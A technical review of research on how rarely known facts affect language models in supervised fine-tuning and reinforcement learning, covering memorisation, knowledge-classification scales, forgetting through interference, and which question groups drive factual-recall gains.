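Rare training examples may matter mainly for similar rare test cases. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined the influence of training image *i* on test image *j* as

$$\text{infl}(i,j) = P(j \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(j \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained without } i).$$

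If *j* is the training image itself, this difference measures memorisation, or how much the network needs to have trained on the image to label it correctly. These estimates come from retraining, not from gradients as influence scores do. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images. About 1,200 networks trained without any given image, so the same runs provided a comparison for every image.

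They found 1,015 pairs in which the network had memorised the training image and that image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of the 888, only one training image had an effect this large.

The researchers then retrained without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, of which those test images accounted for 2.4. The memorised images therefore helped almost only with the test images paired with them.

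In Feldman and Zhang's study, a rare image is one whose label the network cannot work out from the other images, which differs from a fact that few documents state. The results also do not carry over easily to held-out questions, because most pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and Yang and colleagues delete the corresponding pairs of questions from their tests. The other pairs looked alike without being copies. The memorised images included both wrongly labelled images and unusual but correctly labelled ones. Questions that a model never answers correctly may be a similar mixture.

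### Measuring how often the model is right

Accessibility, the number of correct answers in 128 samples for a question, measures the second kind of rarity. As in their reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues sample at temperature 1 and use a language model to grade the answers. They give the model being tested no example questions. For their training experiments, they grouped questions by whether they had 0, 1–2, 3–64, or at least 65 correct answers, then left out the 1–2 group because such small counts are hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

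An earlier scale, SLiCK, has four classes. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* to study how supervised fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained and so needed examples of how to answer. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen questions of the same type with their answers. They took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 for each prompt, then graded the resulting 170 answers per question by exact match.

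| Class | Correct greedy answers, of 10 | Correct samples, of 160 | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 10 | any number | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | at least 1 | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
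| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The samples are weaker evidence of what the model knows than the class names suggest. The samples for Scott McGrew included "Musician" as well as "Journalist", so the model may have been guessing common occupations. If so, the fact is classed as WeaklyKnown only because the answer is easy to guess.

To check the Unknown class, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other questions. It then answered at most 3.2 per cent of Unknown test questions correctly, which they take as a strong sign that it did not know most of these facts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because supervised fine-tuning may be poor at improving recall. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised accuracy on Natural Questions by less than 3 points for OLMo and Qwen, and lowered it slightly for Llama.

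### Where accessibility and SLiCK disagree

Accessibility and SLiCK can rank two questions in opposite orders, because accessibility measures how much probability the correct answer has, while the top SLiCK classes depend on whether it is the most likely answer. Suppose each answer is a single token and the prompt makes no difference. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 and 90 wrong answers have 0.01 each, greedy decoding always picks the correct one. The question is HighlyKnown, yet only about 13 of 128 samples would be correct. On another question, the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer has 0.6. About 51 of 128 samples would be correct, but greedy decoding would always fail, so the question would be WeaklyKnown.

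They can also disagree about which questions the model never answers correctly. Temperature 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes unlikely answers even less likely. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.02, one rival has 0.5, and 48 others have 0.01 each. At temperature 0.5, the correct answer's probability falls to about 0.0016. The chance of at least one correct sample is 92 per cent in the accessibility test, but only 22 per cent across SLiCK's 160 samples. SLiCK would usually classify this question as Unknown, even though it draws more samples.

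Exact match puts more questions in the Unknown class because it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Varying the prompt has the opposite effect. SLiCK uses ten prompts, so the model has nine other chances if one prompt leads it to a wrong answer, whereas accessibility relies on a single prompt. Gekhman and colleagues found that when they used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions classed as Unknown. Applying both scales to the same model and questions would show how often they disagree.

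### What no correct answers in 128 samples shows

If each sample is correct with probability *p*, the chance that all 128 are wrong is

$$P(0 \text{ correct}) = (1-p)^{128}.$$

| Probability of a correct answer | Chance of none in 128 samples |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 53% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 2.3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.1% |

Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 2.3 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the probability of a correct answer were higher, the chance of seeing none would be below 5 per cent. The lower bound is zero, so the result is compatible both with a fact that was absent from the training data and with one that the model would produce once in 100 attempts.

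The number of questions in a set with no correct samples does not show how many facts the model is missing. Suppose that, of 10,000 questions, 1,000 have no chance of a correct answer, 1,000 have a 0.5 per cent chance, 1,000 have a 1 per cent chance, and the rest have at least a 10 per cent chance. About 1,800 questions would have no correct samples, although the model could produce the right answer to 800 of them. A set with 1,800 impossible questions and no difficult ones would give the same total. In Yang and colleagues' training data, about 18 per cent of the questions also have no correct samples.

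Another 128 samples would distinguish the two cases. About 450 of the 1,800 questions would have at least one correct answer in the first case, and none would in the second. The difference matters for interpreting reinforcement learning on the zero group, because a correct answer can earn a reward only if the model eventually produces it.

A fact can be missing from the weights and still have a count above zero. A model that guesses at random among 20 countries will almost certainly name the right one at least once in 128 samples. Missing facts are therefore more likely to fall in the zero group if the answer is a person's name or an exact date than if it is a country or an occupation.

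The group also includes questions with faulty reference answers. If the reference is wrong, the grader rejects the true answer every time the model gives it. If 2 per cent of 10,000 references were wrong and all 200 of those questions had no correct samples, they would make up 11 per cent of a zero group of 1,800. Ambiguous questions cause the same problem. Several places in the United States are called Benedict, but the reference answer to the SLiCK question is correct only for the one in Hubbard County, Minnesota, and even "Minnesota" would fail under exact match.

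Using a language model as judge reduces the wording problem but doesn't remove it, because the judge still rejects some answers that people accept. If the judge always rejects the tested model's usual wording of a correct answer, a fact the model recalls easily can have an accessibility of zero. More sampling would not reveal this, but a person could notice it by reading the rejected answers.

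## Which examples help and which harm in supervised fine-tuning

Questions that a model almost never answers correctly tend to lower its accuracy on other facts when used in supervised fine-tuning, although they can be among the most useful in reinforcement learning. Researchers measured this harm in 2024 by comparing groups of training examples, and in 2026 they used invented facts to test its possible causes.

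### An early comparison of known and unknown facts

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, fine-tuned one copy of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7B on 2,500 questions the model had answered correctly and another copy on 2,500 it had answered wrongly. On a further 2,000 questions, the first copy scored 33.0 per cent by exact match, the second 27.6 per cent, and a third, trained on a mixture, 29.3 per cent.

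This result is now mainly of historical interest. The gap of 109 questions is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test questions, but the two training sets probably differed in subject as well as familiarity. The models did well on questions about countries and badly on questions about dates, so a random sample of the questions they answered correctly would contain more about countries.

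Even fine-tuning on known facts did not clearly improve recall. The model's output contained the correct answer for 35.2 per cent of the questions before fine-tuning and 33.9 per cent after fine-tuning on known facts. This measure favours the model before fine-tuning, because it wrote longer answers. With ten example questions in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model scored 35 per cent by exact match. Known facts did less harm than unknown ones, but most of the rise in exact match came from changes in the form of the answers.

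### Changing the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues used SLiCK to sort questions into four classes, from HighlyKnown to Unknown, by how reliably the pretrained model answers them. Their training sets differed only in the share of Unknown facts. Each had 6,142 questions, with the same proportions of 12 types, such as where a person was born or which label represents a musician. No subject of a training question appeared in the test set.

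They trained PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, after which it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its accuracy at the best stopping point, which they chose using a separate set of questions and which usually came after 5 to 10 epochs.

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, whatever the length of training. The drop was largest after 50 epochs, when it reached as much as 14 points. But a set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the model might have had fewer useful examples to learn from. To test this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest.

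At the best stopping point, deleting the Unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without them did much better, and the difference grew with the number deleted. The same examples therefore became clearly harmful as training continued.

Deleting half the data without replacing it shortens 50 epochs from 2,400 steps to about 1,200. The shorter training can't explain the result, because a model trained on a full-sized set of known facts also lost very little accuracy between the best stopping point and the end of training.

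The harm appears as the model learns the Unknown examples, which it learns more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, it reproduces most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones.

### A regression over groups of examples

Gekhman and colleagues summarised this pattern with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{known}} \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unknown}} \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

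Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and each *N* is the number of examples in that group that the model has fitted, meaning it now gives the training answer. The researchers measured test accuracy and both counts after every epoch for every mixture, then found the coefficients that best matched the results. They repeated this with seven types of question absent from training.

| Test questions | Starting level β₀ | Known coefficient | Unknown coefficient | Share of variance explained |
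|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 86% |
| New types | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 95% |

When half of the fine-tuning examples are Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6 per cent if the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4 per cent if it has fitted both. The measured accuracy was 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point and 38.8 per cent at the end of training. Both predictions are 2.4 points too low, but the predicted fall of 4.2 points matches the measured fall.

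The regression attributes changes in accuracy to groups of examples, so each example in a group gets an equal share of the group's coefficient. A fitted known example adds about 0.0012 points, and a fitted Unknown example subtracts about 0.0014. Removing one example at a time could not detect effects that small, but thousands of such examples together change accuracy by several points.

The formula has no term for interactions, so it treats the two groups as independent.

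The regression coefficients are weaker evidence of causation than the deletion experiment. Gekhman and colleagues controlled how many Unknown examples each training set contained, but not how many the model had fitted after each epoch. That number rises with training time, so its effect is hard to separate from other effects of long training. Successive epochs of one run also give similar measurements, so the regression has fewer independent observations than data points.

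The harm extends to new types of question. Fitting a fact the model didn't know about where a place is located can make it wrongly answer a question about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think this supports the idea that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for.

### Why partly known facts helped most

Gekhman and colleagues trained on each class separately, again with 6,142 examples, and on a mixture with the classes in their natural proportions. The comparison tests whether the safest way to avoid the harm from Unknown facts is to train only on HighlyKnown facts, which the model answers correctly under every prompt. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

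| Training examples | All questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions | All questions, after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
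| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

(The first four columns of results are for the best stopping point.)

Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model answers correctly under some prompts and wrongly under others, gave the best result. It beat training on HighlyKnown facts by 3.1 points, about 2.5 of which came from MaybeKnown test questions. All the training sets teach the same short form of answer, so form alone is unlikely to explain the lead. A plausible reason is that the model is already nearly certain of HighlyKnown answers, which leaves little for training to improve. The weights also hold the answers to MaybeKnown facts, but training can still make those answers easier to produce.

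The two best sets differ by only 0.1 points. Averaging the results for the separate classes, weighted by their shares in the natural mixture, gives about 40 per cent at the best stopping point and 35 per cent after 50 epochs, but the mixture itself scored 43.5 and 41.8 per cent. The classes therefore interact, and a quarter of the data seems to provide most of the benefit of a full set of MaybeKnown facts. A regression with one coefficient for all known facts also cannot separate the effects of HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown examples.

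The significance tests compared models across subsets of the test questions, so they don't account for differences between training runs. All the results come from one model, though raising or lowering the learning rate tenfold led to the same conclusions.

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts alone, the model answered 44 per cent of the HighlyKnown questions incorrectly. Much of the lost accuracy was therefore on facts it could recall before fine-tuning.

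Replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know" reduced this damage. When half the training questions were Unknown, the model answered 59 per cent of the test questions at the best stopping point and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 epochs. The model made fewer errors than under ordinary training, but at the best stopping point it correctly answered only 36 per cent of all test questions, compared with 43 per cent.

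### Guessing and inattention to the subject

Two other studies from 2024, on models that are now old, proposed explanations for what unfamiliar facts do. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from the difficulty of learning many unrelated answers. A model can reduce its loss on all the unfamiliar examples at once by learning a single response that suits them on average:

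$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \ell(P, s_i),$$

where *P* is a distribution over answers that ignores the question, and *s*ᵢ is the training answer or the reward rule for example *i*. The researchers predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

In an experiment with Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards B and C when the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. When those correct answers were spread evenly from A to D, so were the model's guesses.

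Under reinforcement learning, whether the model guessed depended on the reward for abstaining. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing could not score lower than abstaining, so the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0, answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was above 60 per cent, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

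In these experiments, the models still favoured the right answer on familiar questions. Kang and colleagues' work therefore explains wrong answers to unfamiliar questions better than it explains the loss of known facts.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied how fine-tuning can reduce factual accuracy, using a simulation in which pretraining covers every fact, some often and others rarely. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10 per cent better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest, so the choice of examples can reduce accuracy even when they contain no new facts. The gap shrank with more pretraining, which suggests that the effect depends on how firmly the model has stored the fine-tuning facts.

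Their explanation concerns attention, the part of the network that controls how much each token draws on the others. In a network with one layer, the score of answer *a* is

$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\, \phi(a)^\top W \phi(s) + (1 - \alpha)\, \phi(a)^\top W \phi(q),$$

where *s* is the subject, *q* the type of question, φ the list of numbers for a token, *W* a matrix of learned weights, and α the share of attention on the subject. The first product, φ(*a*)ᵀ*W*φ(*s*), measures how strongly the network has stored the fact.

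In the question about George Rankin's occupation, suppose his name favours "politician" over "actor" by 4 and the question type favours "actor" by 1 (all numbers here are invented). The right answer wins if 4α is greater than 1 − α, so the subject needs more than 20 per cent of the attention. If the name favours "politician" by only 1, the subject needs more than 50 per cent. If α fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the model would still answer correctly in the first case but not in the second, even though *W* had not changed.

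Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in this network, training on weakly stored facts shifts attention away from the subject, while training on strongly stored facts shifts it back. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B scored higher after fine-tuning on the better-known half of the data than on the other half, by 6 points on PopQA, 4 on EntityQuestions (the source of Gekhman and colleagues' questions) and 7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Fine-tuning on the better-known half also matched the scores from fine-tuning on all the data.

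### Forgetting while learning new facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the earlier experiment with more clearly separated groups of facts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts of the same four types. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent in the first one or two epochs, as the model learned the format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. Without Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

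The researchers then trained only the attention layers, or only the feed-forward layers, which process the numbers for each token separately.

| Training | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
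| All layers, no Unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model still learned to answer questions, answering correctly for 95 per cent of the known facts in the training data. It learned almost none of the unknown facts and forgot little. This suggests that the harm comes from learning new facts rather than from seeing them in the data.

Training the feed-forward layers alone caused the whole loss, which also counts against the idea that fine-tuning damages recall mainly by shifting attention away from the subject. Changes to those layers can alter attention indirectly, though, by changing its inputs. The result may also depend on model size. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, limiting training to the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to limit it further, to a single kind of attention matrix.

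Self-distillation let the model learn the new facts with much less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues first trained for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy of the model as a teacher. They then trained on everything with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

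leaving out a temperature setting. The second term grows as the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's. Held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak. Compared with the model that had no Unknown facts in its data, the cost was 5 points with self-distillation and 18 without it.

Methods that restrict the weights instead of the output probabilities were less effective. The best of them, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, ended at 83 per cent.

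Leaving out Unknown facts did not protect every kind of fact. When the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown questions, which make up about 5 per cent of the data, fell from around 16 per cent to below 5 per cent. It fell only to about 14 per cent when the training data included Unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on HighlyKnown facts gave poor results on less certain facts, so the same examples can help a model recall one group of facts and harm its recall of another.

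The researchers also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only in passing. Final accuracy on known facts was 79.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2 per cent with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so the difference is about 13 questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered about 6 fewer questions correctly than it had before fine-tuning.

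### Made-up names and random identifiers

Three explanations fit the results of the group comparisons. The model may learn to guess, it may run out of capacity and overwrite old facts, or a new fact may interfere with stored facts about similar entities. Varying the share of Unknown facts, or deleting them, could show that fitting them reduces accuracy on known facts. It could not distinguish between the explanations, because a real unknown fact requires an answer the model has no basis for, takes up storage, and usually involves a name that resembles familiar ones.

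Kaplan and colleagues separated these properties with invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same questions and the same real countries as answers, and the model learned every new fact in each set.

Fine-tuning on a million facts with made-up names lowered accuracy on real known facts by 39 points, compared with about 4 points for a million facts with random identifiers. Using invented countries or random labels as answers hardly changed either figure.

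The researchers also replaced one or two pieces of each made-up name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar each kind of name was to real cities inside the untrained model, using the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. A cosine of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Forgetting rose with similarity:

| Name of the new place, with 10,000 facts | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
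|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Made-up name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Made-up name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Made-up name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

### Weighing the three explanations

Limited capacity is the explanation with the least support. The model stored a million new facts under random identifiers and lost few old ones, so 8,000 facts are very unlikely to have filled it. This result does not show how much the model could store, because a million such facts contain little information for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each fact picks one of about 200 countries, which takes fewer than 8 bits, so the total is less than 8 million bits. A shortage of capacity could still matter with far more data.

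If the model learned to guess on every question, both kinds of name should do similar harm, so Kaplan and colleagues find the contrast hard to reconcile with guessing alone. However, a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like those in the new examples. "Loc_fcfb46ee" is easy to tell apart from "Milan", while "Bergadena" is not, and adding random pieces makes the difference clearer. Such selective guessing could also produce the steady rise in the table.

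Interference predicts the effect of similarity more directly. Kaplan and colleagues model factual memory as a matrix that links a list of numbers for each subject, called its key *k*, to a direction *u* for each answer. A training step of size η on a new subject with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by

$$\eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle,$$

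where ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The second factor is the overlap between the subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan if the two keys are similar. The fact about Milan is lost once "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A random identifier with the same answer has less effect because its key overlaps less.

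Changes inside the network support this account. The model's internal representations of held-out entities shifted by about 5 per cent during training on random identifiers and by 11 per cent during training on made-up names. With self-distillation, the shift from training on made-up names was only about 5 per cent. But the effect of self-distillation alone doesn't distinguish interference from guessing, because keeping the model close to its earlier probabilities would also suppress a new guessing habit.

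Kaplan and colleagues' theory, in which forgetting rises with the sum of the squared overlaps, wrongly predicts that a million random identifiers would cause more forgetting than 10,000 made-up names. With an average overlap of 0.45, the identifiers would give a sum of at least 200,000, while the sum for the names cannot exceed 10,000 because no overlap is greater than 1. But the identifiers caused about 4 points of forgetting, compared with 10.3 for the names. The similarity measured inside the model may include a component that all names share and that has no effect on recall. The theory would give the right order only if the overlap that affects recall were below about 0.1 for random identifiers.

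Of the three possible causes of forgetting known facts, interference still has the most support, at least for the 1.5-billion-weight model and the single type of question in this test. The model's wrong answers could distinguish interference from guessing more clearly. If interference is responsible, then when the model gives the wrong country for a real city, it should tend to give the country assigned to the invented places with the most similar names. A general habit of guessing would not produce this pattern.

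It is also unclear whether fine-tuning erases the forgotten facts from the weights. Kaplan and colleagues note that interference may block recall without erasing the knowledge. Probing the model before and after fine-tuning, as in the research on hidden knowledge, could show how many of the forgotten facts remain in the weights.

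## Which examples drive the gain in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, training on facts the model doesn't know tends to lower its accuracy on other facts. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in reinforcement learning. When they trained on different groups of questions separately, the group the model had never answered correctly beforehand produced the largest gain. They write in their abstract that these questions, about 18 per cent of the training data, "drive" about 83 per cent of the gain. This is good evidence that hard factual questions are useful in reinforcement learning, but it does not show how much of the gain came from each training question.

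### Training on one group at a time

The experiment, from May 2026, used Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The researchers grouped the training questions by accessibility, meaning how many of 128 answers sampled before training were correct. They cut the groups to equal size, trained a separate model on each, and compared each model's gain on held-out questions with the gain from training on the full data. The table gives averages over the models and question sets.

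| Correct answers in 128 samples | Recovered gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1 to 2 | not tested |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 0 and 3 to 64 together | 100% |

The full data had 10,000 questions, so no single group had more than about 1,800. Every run made eight passes through its data with the same settings. If a batch holds 128 questions, a run takes 625 batches on the full data and about 112 on a group of 1,800. The zero group therefore recovered most of the gain in less than a fifth of the training.

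The full gains in these six cases average 11.8 points of accuracy, so the zero group's lead is about 1.5 points over the group with 3 to 64 correct samples and about 6 points over the most accessible group.

A gap of 6 points is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs, but a gap of 1.5 points is only about 50 of the 3,300 test questions in Natural Questions, and two runs on identical data could plausibly differ by much of that. Averaging over six cases reduces the noise, but Yang and colleagues mention no repeated runs with different seeds. The evidence that highly accessible questions teach little is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the zero group teaches the most.

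### How a rare correct answer becomes common

Most questions in the zero group give no reward signal at first. The model attempts each question five times per pass, or 40 times in all. If the probability of a correct answer stays at *p*, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

| Probability of a correct answer | At least one success in the first 5 attempts | At least one success in 40 attempts |
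|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 33% |
| 2.3% | 11% | 61% |

In the invented training set, about 1,800 of the 10,000 questions had no correct samples. Of these, 1,000 had no chance of a correct answer, about 530 had a chance of 0.5 per cent per attempt, and about 280 had a chance of 1 per cent. If these probabilities never changed, the model would answer about 190 of the 1,800 correctly at least once during training, including about 27 on the first pass. A typical batch on that pass would contain two questions with a reward signal and 126 without one. A small minority of the zero group may therefore account for the group's whole effect.

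The probabilities change during training, however. When one answer in a group of five is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5. Suppose this happens on the first pass and raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 to 3 per cent. The chance of at least one more success in the remaining 35 attempts is then 66 per cent instead of 30. Each success makes the next more likely, and training on other questions can also raise the probability before the model has answered this one correctly.

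Yang and colleagues found that the average reward on the zero group started near zero and rose steadily during training for all three models, which fits this account. But an average reward of 0.1 could mean that the model always answers the same 180 of 1,800 questions correctly, or that it answers each question correctly one time in ten. Counting the questions that ever earned a reward would show how many contributed to the rise.

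Reinforcement learning can also make rare answers rarer. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO steadily suppressed uncommon but useful words in mathematical reasoning, such as "wait" and "perhaps". A correct name with a probability of 1 per cent could be suppressed in the same way before the model produces it.

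The high advantage of a lone success does not by itself explain why the zero group did better than the group with 3 to 64 correct samples. When four of five answers are correct, each gets +0.5, for the same total of +2 as a lone success. If every answer is a single token, both cases raise the score of the correct answer by the same amount, and two or three correct answers raise it slightly more. Groups with both correct and incorrect answers are also far more common for questions of medium difficulty. At a success rate of 50 per cent, 94 per cent of groups of five are mixed in this way, compared with 5 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent.

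Based on these figures, the zero group should start slowly, but it may catch up because its questions provide a signal for longer. When the model answers a question correctly half the time, it can learn to answer it reliably within a few passes, after which the rewards for that question no longer differ.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) measured this effect in mathematics by training Qwen3-4B on different tenths of a set of school problems. Groups of rollouts had mixed results in 34 per cent of training steps for the hardest tenth and 4 per cent for the easiest. Across all the paper's models and training sets, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the gain. Counting how often rollouts have mixed results in the factual runs would test whether hard factual questions also stay useful for longer.

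### What "83 per cent of the gain" means

The three recovered gains add up to 184 per cent because each is the gain from one group without the others. The zero group and the group with 3 to 64 correct samples would produce 153 per cent of the gain if their effects added up, but together they produced 100 per cent. The model apparently learns much of the same thing from both groups.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because Yang and colleagues cut the single groups and the pairs to different sizes. The rise from 83 to 100 per cent may come from combining two kinds of question or just from having more questions. Training on a pair cut to the size of a single group would separate these effects.

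They also did not remove the zero group from the full data, which would show whether the gain depends on it. Their results suggest that removing it would reduce the gain by at most about 30 per cent, because the questions with 3 to 64 correct samples would remain, and a subset of these alone recovered 70 per cent of the gain. This assumes that adding the other remaining questions does no harm, which may not hold, since adding hard problems to easier ones has lowered the gain in mathematics.

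There is also no comparison with a random sample of the same size, which matters because a small set can recover most of a gain whatever its difficulty. In the experiment on school mathematics, Pikus and colleagues found that training on a random tenth of the problems raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 29.5 points, against 34.2 for the hardest tenth. If 1,800 random factual questions recovered 80 per cent of the full gain, the 83 per cent figure would be weak evidence that inaccessible facts in particular drive it.

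The groups probably differ in type of answer as well as accessibility. The zero group likely contains more hard-to-guess answers, such as personal names and exact dates, and training on these may have a different effect from training on countries and occupations. Matching the groups by type of answer before training would remove this difference.

Finally, the experiment did not score individual questions. The gain from the zero group could come from every question helping a little, or from 200 questions while 1,600 do nothing. Someone choosing training data can use the group result in either case, but it doesn't show which facts to look for.

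### Rewards that ignore the correct answer

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect of the zero group to reinforcement of rare correct answers. If they are right, the gain should disappear when the reward no longer depends on correctness, but they don't report a control that tests this.

Experiments in mathematics show why the control matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from a starting accuracy of 49.4 per cent.

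| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers used only problems where the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. If they had published only the result for correct rewards, readers would naturally have credited the 29-point gain to learning from correct solutions.

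This effect also occurs when rewards are rare. The gains were similar when only one answer in 1,000, chosen at random, earned a reward, though training took a different length of time. When no answer earned a reward, the model did not change. A run on the zero group also begins with very few rewards, so their scarcity doesn't show that the correct names cause the gain.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code, without running it. Its answers are correct 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without it. Training with random rewards raised how often it wrote code from 65 to over 90 per cent. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this rise to GRPO's clip, which limits increases in the probability of rare tokens more than common ones and can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

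A competing explanation is that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones, and collapsed when the rewards were inverted. The review also cites research finding that the clip's effect is too small to explain the gains, and describes the question as open.

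If random rewards can make stored solutions to mathematics problems easier to produce, as the memory explanation holds, they might do the same for stored facts. Although recalling a test answer is a flaw in a mathematics experiment, closed-book question answering is meant to test recall, so the factual gain would be real without depending on rare correct answers.

Two results make it unlikely that random rewards could produce the whole factual gain. First, spurious rewards in mathematics mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, including the same version of Llama-3.1-8B that Yang and colleagues trained. That model had their largest gain on Natural Questions, at 16 points. Second, rewards based on exact match raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 1 to 4 points, so evidently not every reward produces a large gain.

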